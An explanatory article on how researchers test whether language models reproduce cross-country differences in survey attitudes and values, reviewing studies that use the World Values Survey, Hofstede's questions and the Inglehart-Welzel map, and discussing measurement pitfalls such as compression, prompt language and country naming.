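# Testing whether language models reproduce cross-cultural differences in human attitudes

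## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. They can answer survey questions, and on request they will answer as a Nigerian or a Swede might. Survey researchers have asked real Nigerians and Swedes such questions for decades. Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether the models' answers differ between countries in the same way that people's do.

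The World Values Survey asks people how far divorce can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) compares 24 countries by the share of people who answered 8 or more, which it counts as "justifiable". That share was 5% in Nigeria, 14% in China, 38% in the United States and 79% in Sweden. The country mean, which is the average answer in a country, also varies widely. It was about 2.3 in Pakistan in 2018 (World Values Survey, 2024) and 8.4 in Sweden in 2011 (World Values Survey, 2021).

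A language model might reproduce a cross-cultural difference in attitudes in several senses, and people who report that a model "captures" such differences do not always say which sense they mean.

### Four meanings of "reproduce"

In the plainest sense, a model reproduces cross-cultural differences in attitudes to divorce if it gives the right average for each country, about 2.3 for Pakistan and about 8.4 for Sweden. A weaker requirement is that it put the countries in the right order, with Nigeria below China, China below the United States and Sweden at the top, whatever the exact numbers. We could also require the right distances between countries, so that Pakistan and Sweden are six points apart rather than two. Finally, we could require the right distribution of answers within each country, since people in the same country disagree about divorce.

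A simulation can easily match the human averages, order or distances without matching all three. The table starts from regional averages on the divorce question, which Rojas López (2026) calculated from the World Values Survey in *Aceptación del divorcio en el mundo*. The three simulations are invented.

| Region | Survey average | Simulation, all too high | Simulation, too close together | Simulation, small errors |
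|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Latin America | 5.2 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Europe and North America | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Oceania | 7.4 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

A level shift, such as adding 1.5 to every human average, makes all the averages wrong but preserves their order and the distances between them. Compression, such as halving those distances, also preserves the order, but here it puts Africa a full point too high and Oceania almost a point too low. Exaggeration is the opposite of compression, with simulated averages further apart than the human ones. The simulation in the last column has the smallest errors of the three, but it is the only one that puts the averages in the wrong order.

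A model can also match a country's average answer without matching how its people's answers are distributed. Of the 1,971 Pakistanis who answered the divorce question, 1,273 chose 1 and 49 chose 10. Only 160, about one in twelve, chose 2, the whole number nearest the mean. A model that answered 2 every time would still be within 0.4 of the country mean. The within-country spread is how much people in the same country differ, and it doesn't necessarily change with the mean. The standard deviation is 2.3 in both Pakistan and Sweden, although their mean answers are toward opposite ends of the scale.

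Real models fail in these separate ways too. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a test of ten models on 63 survey questions, measures variation between countries by dividing the standard deviation of the country means by their average. On divorce, this ratio is 0.30 for eleven real populations but only 0.09 for models told in English which country to answer for, so the models heavily compress the differences. Averaged over all the World Values Survey questions in the test, the ratios are 0.21 and 0.18, and a reader who saw only those averages would think the models had the distances between countries about right.

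A model's answers can vary more across cultures without matching the real differences more closely. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), asking in the local language instead of English removed between 22% and 69% of the compression in four models. In a follow-up check that crossed four societies with four languages, the added variation followed the real differences more closely in only two of the four models.

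### The surveys and the map

Every test compares the model's answers with a human benchmark, meaning survey data from real respondents. The usual choice is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run since 1981 and has reached 120 countries over seven waves, the latest from 2017 to 2022. Its questionnaire has nearly 300 questions on religion, family, politics, work and other topics. Researchers can download individual respondents' answers, so they can use the WVS to test all four senses of "reproduce". For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses 101 WVS questions to test four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

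The European Social Survey is similar but covers a smaller area. Since 2002, it has interviewed people in about thirty countries roughly every two years on subjects such as politics, immigration and personal values. It too releases individual answers.

The right order of countries is specific to a question and a time, and the wording of the question can make a large difference. In 2025, the Global Attitudes survey by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether divorce is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports that only 12% of South Koreans called it unacceptable, compared with 16% of Poles. On the WVS scale, however, South Korea looks much less accepting than Poland, with 11% of answers at 8 or above compared with Poland's 28%. The several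 years between the two surveys may account for part of the reversal, because opinion changes over time. For example, the share of Kenyans who call divorce wrong fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025.

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed the Values Survey Module (VSM) from a survey of employees at a large international company. It has 24 questions, and a simple formula combines the answers to four of them into a score on each of six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (now "motivation towards achievement and success"), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out two problems with using the VSM as a benchmark. The public human data give each country's score on the dimensions but no answers to individual questions, so researchers can't check a model's distribution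 of answers against them. Each score also includes an unreported constant, so researchers can't compare absolute values, only the order of countries' scores and the distances between them.

The Inglehart-Welzel map uses answers to ten survey questions to place countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values and covers attitudes to religion, family and authority. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance of diversity. Each country is a point, and countries with more similar values are closer together. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) stresses that neither axis measures progress. Researchers can also place a language model on the map as if it were a country, as Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) did with five GPT models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. But a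 single point doesn't show how much people within a country disagree, so comparing points can't test whether a model reproduces that disagreement.

### Cultural prompting and value profiles

When the prompt names no country, a model gives its default answers. Cultural prompting adds the country: it instructs the model to answer as a person from a named place, or to predict that person's answer. Adapted from the wording in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, a prompt for the divorce question would run roughly like this:

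> Reply from the perspective of a Nigerian person. How justifiable is divorce? Give a number from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

Anything Nigerian about the answer has to come from what the model picked up in training. A value profile puts the values into the prompt instead. It describes where a person or a country stands on a set of values and leaves the model to work out what follows for some other question. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, build such profiles from real WVS respondents. They take one person's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and have a language model turn each answer into a sentence. The sentences together form a persona, the description of one respondent whose part the tested model then plays. They repeat this for many respondents from a country and average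 the results. An invented example in the same spirit:

> You live in Nigeria. Your persona: God is very important in your life. You are very proud of your country. You would welcome greater respect for authority. How justifiable is divorce, from 1 (never) to 10 (always)?

Abels and colleagues test the model on divorce, which is not one of the map's ten questions, so the model cannot copy the answer from the profile.

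The two methods test different abilities. Correct answers when the prompt names a country suggest that the model has some accurate information about that country. If the prompt gives a value profile instead, correct answers suggest that the model can infer some attitudes from others, perhaps even for a country it has little information about.

A match between a model's answers and survey results does not show what produced it. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), which uses the European Social Survey, makes this point about country names. Naming a country may pull the model's answers towards the attitudes people there report in surveys, or towards what others commonly say about the place, and agreement with national averages does not show which. One partial check is a wrong-label control, in which the researcher gives the model the name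 of a different country. If the match does not get worse, the right name was not contributing to it. If it does get worse, the name matters, but the model may still be drawing on the country's reputation.

### The first tests

Much of the present method dates from 2023, when *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* compared models with American opinion polls. Some models trained on human feedback hardly varied their answers, and in one case more than 99% of the answers approved of Joe Biden.

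Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They put 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew and 353 from the World Values Survey, to one model from Anthropic, the company they worked for. They compared the probability the model gave each answer option with the share of people in each country who had picked it. The model's default answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from a given country would respond, the model's answers became most similar to those of people in that country.

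A model can move closer to a country's answers over a whole set of questions and still be far off on single ones. About 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, the same share as among Americans, and 42.1% call it acceptable. Answering as a Russian, the model put 73.9% on "unacceptable", more than double the real share, and 0.5% on "acceptable". Its written explanation relied on a stereotype, appealing to traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

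In *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT Hofstede's 24 questions for the United States, China, Germany, Japan and Spain. Their prompts opened with phrases like "For an average Chinese", in English and then in the country's own language. For each country they correlated ChatGPT's six dimension scores with the human ones, where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse. With the main English prompt, the correlation was 0.70 for the United States, −0.77 for China and −0.66 for Germany. When they asked in Chinese, the correlation for China rose to 0.54. They concluded that ChatGPT fits American culture best and that English prompts reduce the differences between cultures in its answers.

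The correlations are weak evidence for that. Each rests on six numbers, and none of those four is statistically significant. Each also compares scores within one country, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT puts China above or below Germany on any dimension. Hofstede's unreported constants may also differ from one dimension to the next, which is why *LLMs and Cultural Values* does not correlate scores across dimensions. The effect of language has better support. ChatGPT rated interesting work "of utmost importance" to an average Chinese person when the question was in English, but only moderately important when it was in Chinese. The ten later models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* were also about as sensitive to language as to an explicit country instruction.

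*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares eight models with human scores on Hofstede's dimensions for six countries. Cultural prompting brought seven of the models closer to the human scores overall. GPT-5's total distance, for example, fell from 1,174 to 1,006. The exception was Llama 3.1, whose distance rose from 699 to 962. Across all the models combined, the answers for Iran and France moved further from the human scores.

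### Why people want to know

Political scientists, sociologists and behavioural economists increasingly use language models to simulate surveys, some because models cost less than human respondents. A correct average is often not enough for this purpose, because someone who wants to know how a country would split on a question needs the distribution of answers. Abels and colleagues warn that even small errors can matter if they consistently favour one option or one population, and they advise against using simulated answers in place of public consultation.

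The default answers probably matter more for companies that sell one assistant in many countries, since most users are unlikely to begin by stating their nationality. Tao and colleagues worry that when people write emails and posts with a model's help, the text may convey more trust in others, or more support for gender equality, than the writer intended.

That worry is one reason for audits, which test from outside whose values a model expresses. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* came closest to the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. *LLMs and Cultural Values* finds that models lean towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) looks at advice instead of survey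 answers. It gives three models ten personal dilemmas, each ending "What should I do?", across ten countries, and compares how individualist the advice is with each country's WVS score. Nigeria is the most collectivist, at 1.94 out of 5, and Japan is the most individualist, at 4.07, ahead of the United States at 3.52. A model that relied on Japan's reputation for collectivism would therefore wrongly rank it as less individualist than the United States.

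## A complete basic test: placing models on the world map of values

Tao and colleagues published their test of five GPT models in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024. It covers every step from the human data to the final score, and other researchers were still repeating it in 2026. OpenAI released the five models between 2020 and 2024 and has since replaced them, so the scores don't describe its current models. They still show clearly what this kind of test can and can't establish.

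### The human positions

The human benchmark was the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with the European Values Study, a separate survey that asks the same value questions. Tao and colleagues used answers from 393,536 people in 112 countries and territories, collected between 2005 and 2022. The ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map ask:

- how happy people are
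- whether they trust most other people
- whether more respect for authority would be a good thing
- whether they have signed a petition, or might
- how important God is in their lives
- whether homosexuality is justifiable
- whether abortion is justifiable
- how proud they are of their nationality
- which national goals matter most to them
- which qualities children should learn at home

The analysis excludes Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each had no valid answers to at least one question, leaving 107 countries and territories. All five have Muslim majorities, so excluding them means fewer countries in the part of the map that turned out to be furthest from the models.

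Getting from ten answers to a point on the map takes four steps:

1. Standardise each answer by subtracting the average for that question and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a ten-point question would count for more than a four-point one.
2. Run a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the ten answers on which people differ most. Keep the top two and rotate them so that each depends mainly on a few questions. Every respondent now has two scores, PC1 (survival to self-expression) and PC2 (traditional to secular).
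3. Rescale the scores to the units of the published map: x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38, and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.
4. Average the positions of all respondents in a country for each survey year, then average the years.

### The models' positions

Tao and colleagues then put the ten questions to each model and told it to reply with a number or an option and give no reasons. Every prompt opened with a description of the respondent. Prompts that named no country began "You are an average human being", and nine variants used phrases such as "typical person", "individual" or "world citizen" instead. Prompts that named a country added, for example, "born in Thailand and living in Thailand". Ten questions, ten wordings and 107 countries make 10,700 answers per model. The team collected only a tenth as many from GPT-3, because OpenAI withdrew it before they could try more than one wording.

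The model's answers go through the same steps, using the averages, standard deviations and weights from the human data, so adding a model does not alter the map. The last step is to average the positions from the ten wordings. The score for a country is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the model's position and the human one:

d = √((x_model − x_human)² + (y_model − y_human)²)

When the prompt named no country, all five models fell well towards the self-expression end of the map, near Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries. GPT-4o was a distance of 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, the furthest country. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden and GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands. The models differed more on the traditional-secular axis, with no trend from older to newer models.

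These are the models' default answers, but the prompt specified an average human being. Taken literally, that means someone near the middle of the world's population, and few people live in places like Finland. The default position is therefore wrong even as an answer to that prompt.

Naming the country brought the average distance down in every model:

| Model | Average distance, no country | Average distance, country named | Countries that moved closer |
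|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries for which a model improved is a poor guide to how much it improved. GPT-3 moved closer to more countries than GPT-4o did, but its average distance fell by only 0.28. GPT-4o's remaining error of 1.57 is large, about the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

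The averages also hide large differences between countries. With GPT-4o, Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The distances for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland rose similarly.

GPT-4o's default position is a single point, the same for Finland and Jordan, and it happened to lie next to Finland. That closeness doesn't show that the model knew Finnish values before the prompt mentioned Finland. Only the distance after the prompt named Finland, 2.43, reflects how the model responds to the word "Finland". So for judging how well a model can simulate a country, the distance that remains after prompting is more informative than the change. GPT-4o did badly on Taiwan by either measure, with the distance rising from 2.40 to 3.94.

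### What the distance leaves out

When the prompt named the country, GPT-4o placed Finland 2.43 units and Switzerland 2.48 units from their human positions. If both errors point in the same direction (a level shift), the two countries' positions relative to each other are almost exactly right. If the errors point in opposite directions, the gap between the countries is wrong by nearly five units, which is more than the distance from GPT-4o's default position to Jordan. The average distance is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether a model reproduces the *differences* between countries.

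A fall in the average distance doesn't prove that the model can tell countries apart. The default positions lay towards one side of the map, so if naming any country, real or imaginary, pulled the answers towards the middle, the average distance would fall and most countries would "improve". Tao and colleagues compare the prompted distances only with the default ones, which doesn't rule this out. Jordan's 0.36 is some evidence against it, since Jordan is far from the middle, but it is only one country.

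The map also leaves out information. Its two axes capture 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions. A model could get several of the ten wrong in ways that cancel out and still land on the right spot. Showing each country as a single point hides disagreement within the country.

The answer format also adds error. On the trust question, the model must choose between two options. If 30% of a country's people trust most others, the human average is 0.3, but a model that correctly gave the majority answer every time would average 0. Averaging over ten wordings helps only if the wordings produce different answers.

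Finally, all the prompts were in English, and Tao and colleagues caution that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Repeating the map test

The lean towards self-expression has held up across many more models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed twelve models on the map without naming a country. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small models from Chinese developers. Ten produced a position, all in the self-expression half. Tao and colleagues had suggested skewed training text as one possible cause, but the three Qwen2.5 models complicate that explanation because they lean the same way even though their training included a great deal of Chinese.

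How far a given model leans is much less certain. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 5.2 units apart. Nguyen and Ahmad also changed the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative, but not the questions. This moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units, more than twice the average gain from naming the country in any of the five GPT models. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.1. A model's coordinates therefore mean little without some indication of how much they shift with the prompt's wording.

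The two models without a position had refused to answer at least one of the ten questions the map requires. Llama 3.1-8B would not rate homosexuality or abortion under any of thirty prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, declined the question on national pride, which assumes the respondent has a nationality. Refusals cluster on the sensitive questions that do most to separate countries, so researchers can't treat them as random gaps. Tao and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. GPT-3.5-turbo has no position for Libya because it refused the homosexuality question in all ten wordings.

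The benefit of naming the country has also been replicated. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on five models that anyone can download, with a sentence such as "You are a citizen of Jordan" before each question. The average distance from the human positions fell for all five models, most for GPT-OSS 120B (from 3.15 to 1.78) and least for Llama 4 (from 2.82 to 2.01). Llama 3.3 ended up closest, at 0.97.

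They then had a program rewrite the instruction repeatedly and keep whichever version gave the smallest distances, scoring the result on countries the program had not used. With the best version, Llama 4's distance fell to 0.82. Much of its error with the plain sentence therefore came from the wording, and a researcher who had tried only that sentence would have badly underrated the model. Llama 3.3, however, did best with the plain sentence.

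Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, ran the test for 40 countries on newer models: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5. They asked each model what share of the population would choose each option, rather than asking for one person's answer. This removes the problem with the trust question. They also built the axes differently, so their distances are in different units.

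Naming a country in the prompt reduced the average error on their scale from between 0.49 and 0.62 to between 0.15 and 0.24. The reduction was 61% to 71%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the 2024 test. Better models, the new answer format and the smaller set of countries could each explain part of the larger reduction, but this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Daryani and colleagues also provide the baseline that the 2024 test lacks. The average country is 0.40 from the centre of their map, so a model that put every country at the centre would have an average error of 0.40. All four models do clearly better than that, so they distinguish between countries. In five of eight comparisons (four models, two axes), they also spread the countries out about as much as the surveys do. This is considerably stronger evidence than a falling average.

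The models still place some countries poorly. The average error across the four models was 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand, no better than the typical error from guessing the centre. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. Taiwan was one of GPT-4o's worst failures two years earlier, so that weakness persists in newer models.

Daryani and colleagues also examined what period a model's picture of a country dates from, by comparing the models' answers with each survey separately. Tao and colleagues had averaged each country's surveys over as many as seventeen years, so their target for a fast-changing country may not match any actual year. On average, the best-fitting survey was 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini and 7.0 years older for Claude. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference. A model's answers can therefore be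 close to a country's current position but still fit its position some years ago better.

### Country prompts with Hofstede's questions

If naming a country helps only on ten famous questions, that would be a rather narrow success. James Luther and Donald Brown's *The American Ghost in the Machine*, from December 2025, uses Hofstede's 24 questions instead. For each of eight models, they ran the questionnaire 50 times with no country and 50 times for each of six countries, at the setting that makes answers vary most from run to run. They averaged the answers and put them into Hofstede's formulas. The one for power distance is:

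35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + constant

Here m07 is the average answer to question 7, on how important it is to be consulted by one's boss, and m20 is the average answer to question 20, on how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. Luther and Brown had to choose the constants themselves because the human scores include constants that were not reported. They measure distance by adding up the gaps between the model's score and the human score on the six dimensions.

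Seven of the eight models moved closer to the human scores overall, but the results differed greatly between countries. The table adds up the distances of all eight models for each country. Its last column, counted from the study's distances, shows how many models ended up closer to that country than to any of the other five.

| Country named | Total distance, no country | Total distance, country named | Models nearest to the named country |
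|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,028 | 892 | 4 of 8 |
| India | 1,276 | 991 | 4 of 8 |
| Iran | 1,129 | 1,169 | 4 of 8 |
| Japan | 1,675 | 1,355 | 2 of 8 |
| China | 1,677 | 1,388 | 1 of 8 |
| France | 1,310 | 1,489 | 0 of 8 |

The errors for Japan and China fell by nearly a fifth but were still large, at about 28 points per dimension on scales that run roughly from 0 to 100. Every model answering as a French person scored closer to the United States than to France.

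The last column is the most discouraging. Only 15 of the 48 simulated populations were nearest to the country they were supposed to represent, compared with 8 expected by chance. A researcher who saw only that seven of eight models had "moved closer" would probably expect a much better result.

Naming Japan changed GPT-5's answers drastically but barely brought them closer to Japan's human scores. Individualism fell from 78 to −4, and indulgence from 84 to −11. Across all six dimensions, the scores moved by a total of 359 points, yet their distance from the human scores only fell from 255 to 253. Masculinity moved the wrong way, from 68 to 22, although Japan's human score is very high. Luther and Brown suspect that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 overshoot, and these numbers fit that.

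With no country in the prompt, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. But France was the only other Western country in the comparison, so this can't show whether the models are specifically American or would have been even closer to another Western country, such as the Netherlands.

### DeepSeek in English and Chinese

Two of the eight models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and neither had a particularly Chinese profile. One possible reason is that the prompts were in English. Luther and Brown tested this in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), whose title refers to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They asked two DeepSeek and four GPT models Hofstede's questions in English and in simplified Chinese. In each language, the models answered with no country specified, as an American and as a Chinese person. Luther and Brown ran each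 combination 20 times. They set new constants, so their distances can't be compared directly with those in the table above.

The total distance to China across the six models was 1,350 when the prompts were in English and named no country. Switching to Chinese reduced it to 1,145, and naming China in English reduced it to 948. Doing both gave 1,059, a larger distance than naming China in English. The effects of language and country name evidently aren't additive, and asking in the local language isn't automatically the more authentic test.

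The DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all twelve of their runs. The strangest result was that DeepSeek-V3, answering in Chinese as a Chinese person, was 243 points from China and 63 from the United States, the closest match to the United States of any run in the study. GPT-4.1, an American model, gave the closest match to China, at 89 points, when the prompt was in Chinese and named no country.

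## Choosing the countries, the questions and the human data

Tao and colleagues placed models on a map of 107 countries and territories, using ten questions in one language. Luther and Brown's DeepSeek study covered only two countries, which left room to vary the language as well. Researchers have to choose the number of countries early, because each extra country adds to the answers they must collect and the number limits what they can conclude from a match.

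With two countries, each question yields a single gap. The test can show whether the simulated gap has the right sign and about the right size, but random guessing would get the sign right half the time. A correlation across two countries is uninformative because a straight line always fits two points. Using only two countries does make it practical to change one thing at a time (the country, the language or the model) and see which change affects the answers.

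### What many countries add

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models from 2023 and 2024 on 160 World Values Survey questions in 59 countries. The models simulated people from richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. A two-country test could not have shown this pattern, because any two countries differ in many ways besides wealth.

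Their data also give a reason to compare countries. On a measure of how far two sets of answers differ, where 0 means identical, human respondents in different countries were 0.478 apart on average, compared with 0.214 between genders and 0.27 to 0.29 between age, income and education groups.

Covering so many countries limits which questions can be used, though. Of the 257 questions Jian and colleagues started with, only 161 had been asked in all 59 countries. That left no questions on science and only one on corruption, which they also dropped. They also divided each country into groups, such as women aged 18 to 24, and kept any group with more than ten respondents. In a group of eleven, one person's answer moves the result by about nine percentage points, so some of the apparent error in the smallest groups must be noise in the survey.

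Covering many countries doesn't help much if the human data measure something different from what the model is asked to produce. Luo, Du and Qiu (2024), in *On the Cultural Sensitivity of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write ten "I am..." statements as someone from each of 73 countries, then counted the statements that mentioned social roles or groups. GPT-4 wrote fewer of these for more individualist countries, with a correlation of −0.37 (−0.52 when human raters did the counting). But the study measured individualism with Hofstede's published index and had no statements from real people in the 73 countries. It could therefore show that the output varies in the direction theory predicts, but not that a simulated Kenyan mentions family as often as a real one.

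### An experiment on Americans and South Koreans

Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, chose two countries whose people had differed substantially in earlier studies. They used the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, a very short test of the "Big Five" traits. Respondents rate ten descriptions, two per trait, from 1 to 7 for how well each fits them, so each trait score runs from 2 to 14.

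The study is relevant here because its design separates influences that most tests of attitudes confound. However, it measures personality rather than attitudes, and calling oneself anxious differs from judging divorce. The models, which the team queried in August 2023, are also long out of date.

The team told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to play an adult from either the United States or South Korea, and gave them the inventory in either English or Korean. They simulated 1,000 respondents for each of the eight combinations of model, country and language, using the setting that makes answers vary most.

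The main comparison was between GPT-4's simulated Americans answering in English and its simulated Koreans answering in Korean, because the human data were collected in those languages. The human data come from two separate studies, one of the original inventory and one of its Korean adaptation. The Koreans scored lower than the Americans on all five traits, in both the human data and GPT-4's simulations. The table gives the gap for each trait, calculated from the study's averages as the American score minus the Korean score.

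| Trait | People | GPT-4, each country in its own language | GPT-4, both in English | GPT-4, both in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Openness to experience | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

GPT-4 got the direction of all five differences right, but this is limited evidence because the human gaps all point the same way, and a model that gave Koreans lower scores on everything would do just as well. Matching the sizes of the gaps is a harder test. GPT-4 nearly matched the human gap in extraversion but produced less than a third of the gap in openness, which is the largest difference between the real groups but only the third largest between the simulated ones.

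The last two columns show how much of the match came from the country. On conscientiousness, the gap of 1.00 shrinks to 0.14 when both simulated groups answer in the same language. The other 0.86 came from switching the inventory from English to Korean, which also lowered the scores of simulated Americans. On agreeableness, the whole gap came from the language, and naming South Korea in a Korean prompt moved the score slightly in the wrong direction. On extraversion, by contrast, naming the country produced a gap that was much too large in either language, which the switch to Korean happened to offset. A study that ran only the two natural pairings, Americans in English and South Koreans in Korean, would not have revealed any of this.

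Niszczota and colleagues also report that the simulated scores were too high for both groups, by an average of 1.11 points for Americans and 1.70 for Koreans. The larger upward shift for Koreans compresses the gaps between the groups.

The simulated respondents also differed too little from one another. Standard deviations ran from 2.1 to 2.9 among people and from 0.7 to 1.6 in GPT-4's answers. This inflates Cohen's *d*, a popular measure of effect size that divides the gap between two groups by their standard deviation. For agreeableness, *d* was 0.48 among people and 0.88 in the simulation, although the gap in points was smaller in the simulation. The same happened with conscientiousness (0.56 and 1.10). For extraversion, *d* was 0.15 among people and 0.34 in the simulation, for emotional stability 0.49 and 0.52, and for openness 0.99 and 0.59. GPT-4 therefore appears to exaggerate most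 of the differences when they are measured by *d*, although it compressed four of the five in points.

The remaining fault is inconsistency between answers about the same trait. People who describe themselves as anxious tend not to describe themselves as calm. Cronbach's alpha measures this consistency and is 1 when the items on a trait agree perfectly. For emotional stability, it was 0.73 in the original American study and below 0.2 in GPT-4's answers in both languages. GPT-3.5 scored lower still, around or below zero, and 35% of its Korean output was in the wrong format, so the main analysis excludes it.

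All five gaps in the main comparison were statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001), but this adds very little evidence. The calculation treats 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent people, which Niszczota and colleagues call a charitable assumption. The answers also vary so little that almost any gap would be significant.

Even a well-documented difference may be less settled than it looks. The study's supplement quotes a comparison of the same two countries that used a longer inventory. That comparison found a difference in openness of only 0.08 on a standardised scale and a negligible difference in neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). If GPT-4 had shown no gap in openness, it would have failed to match one human benchmark but roughly matched the other.

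### Attitudes to depression in English and Chinese

Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, used the same approach to study an attitude. They gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who can't concentrate and has no energy. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely it would be to recommend a therapist. The prompt was in English or Chinese and described a bilingual respondent from China or the United States. Each model answered 100 times for each combination of language and country, for a total of 800 responses across the two models.

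The prompt's language strongly affected how readily the models recommended therapy. ChatGPT-4o's average rose from 72 in Chinese to 81 in English, whichever country the prompt named. DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 70, and it also recommended therapy more readily as an American (65) than as a Chinese person (52). The published averages imply that DeepSeek's gap between the countries was about 6 points in English and 20 in Chinese, so a researcher who had asked only in English would have concluded that the country hardly mattered.

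On the other question, DeepSeek rated the friend's depression at exactly 40 in all 200 Chinese runs, so those runs showed no difference between countries. In English, it rated the friend 1 point more depressed as an American than as a Chinese person, while ChatGPT-4o, across both languages, rated the friend 2 points less depressed as an American. The study cannot show which model was right, because its human benchmark is an earlier experiment in which Chinese-English bilinguals showed more positive attitudes to mental health issues when they read a scenario in English. That experiment supports the direction of the language effect but does not measure how Chinese and American populations differ. To measure that, Jia and colleagues would have needed survey answers to the same two questions from both countries.

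### Twenty models from two countries

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, did have such answers, and they also varied the models' country of origin. They tested ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese ones, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Each model answered in English and in Chinese, as an American, as a Chinese person and with no nationality, 20 times for each combination of language and nationality. The questions were 19 WVS items on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, and the 36 statements of a moral values questionnaire.

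Each respondent received a similarity score for how closely the pattern of their answers resembled the model's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On the World Values Survey items, similarity to American respondents was about 0.30 higher than similarity to Chinese respondents. No factor in the design came close to closing that gap: similarity rose by 0.042 when the prompt's language matched the respondent's nationality, by 0.038 when the persona did, and by 0.008 when the home country of the model's developer did. Models from Chinese companies favored American respondents' answers almost as much as the other models did.

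The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence because the average Chinese answers on it were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. A model that reproduced the Chinese average perfectly would therefore have looked a little American too. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that each of the 20 models leaned further toward the Americans than the Chinese average did, so their conclusion stands. On the WVS items, the Chinese average was closer to Chinese respondents.

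The study covers only two nationalities, so it can't separate American values from Western ones. Luther and Brown had the same problem because France was their only other Western country. The study's human samples are large, though, with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents to the WVS items. Haslett and colleagues point out that the only human sample in an earlier comparison of American and Chinese models was 30 Chinese university students.

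### From survey answers to a country mean

The WVS releases one row of data per respondent, and a researcher has to turn those rows into country means. Samples never match the population exactly. If a survey reached too many graduates, each graduate should count for a little less, and survey weights do this:

country mean = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₙ)

*Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) sensibly keeps only valid answers, rescales each question to run from 0 to 1 so that questions with different scales are comparable, and applies the survey's respondent weights.

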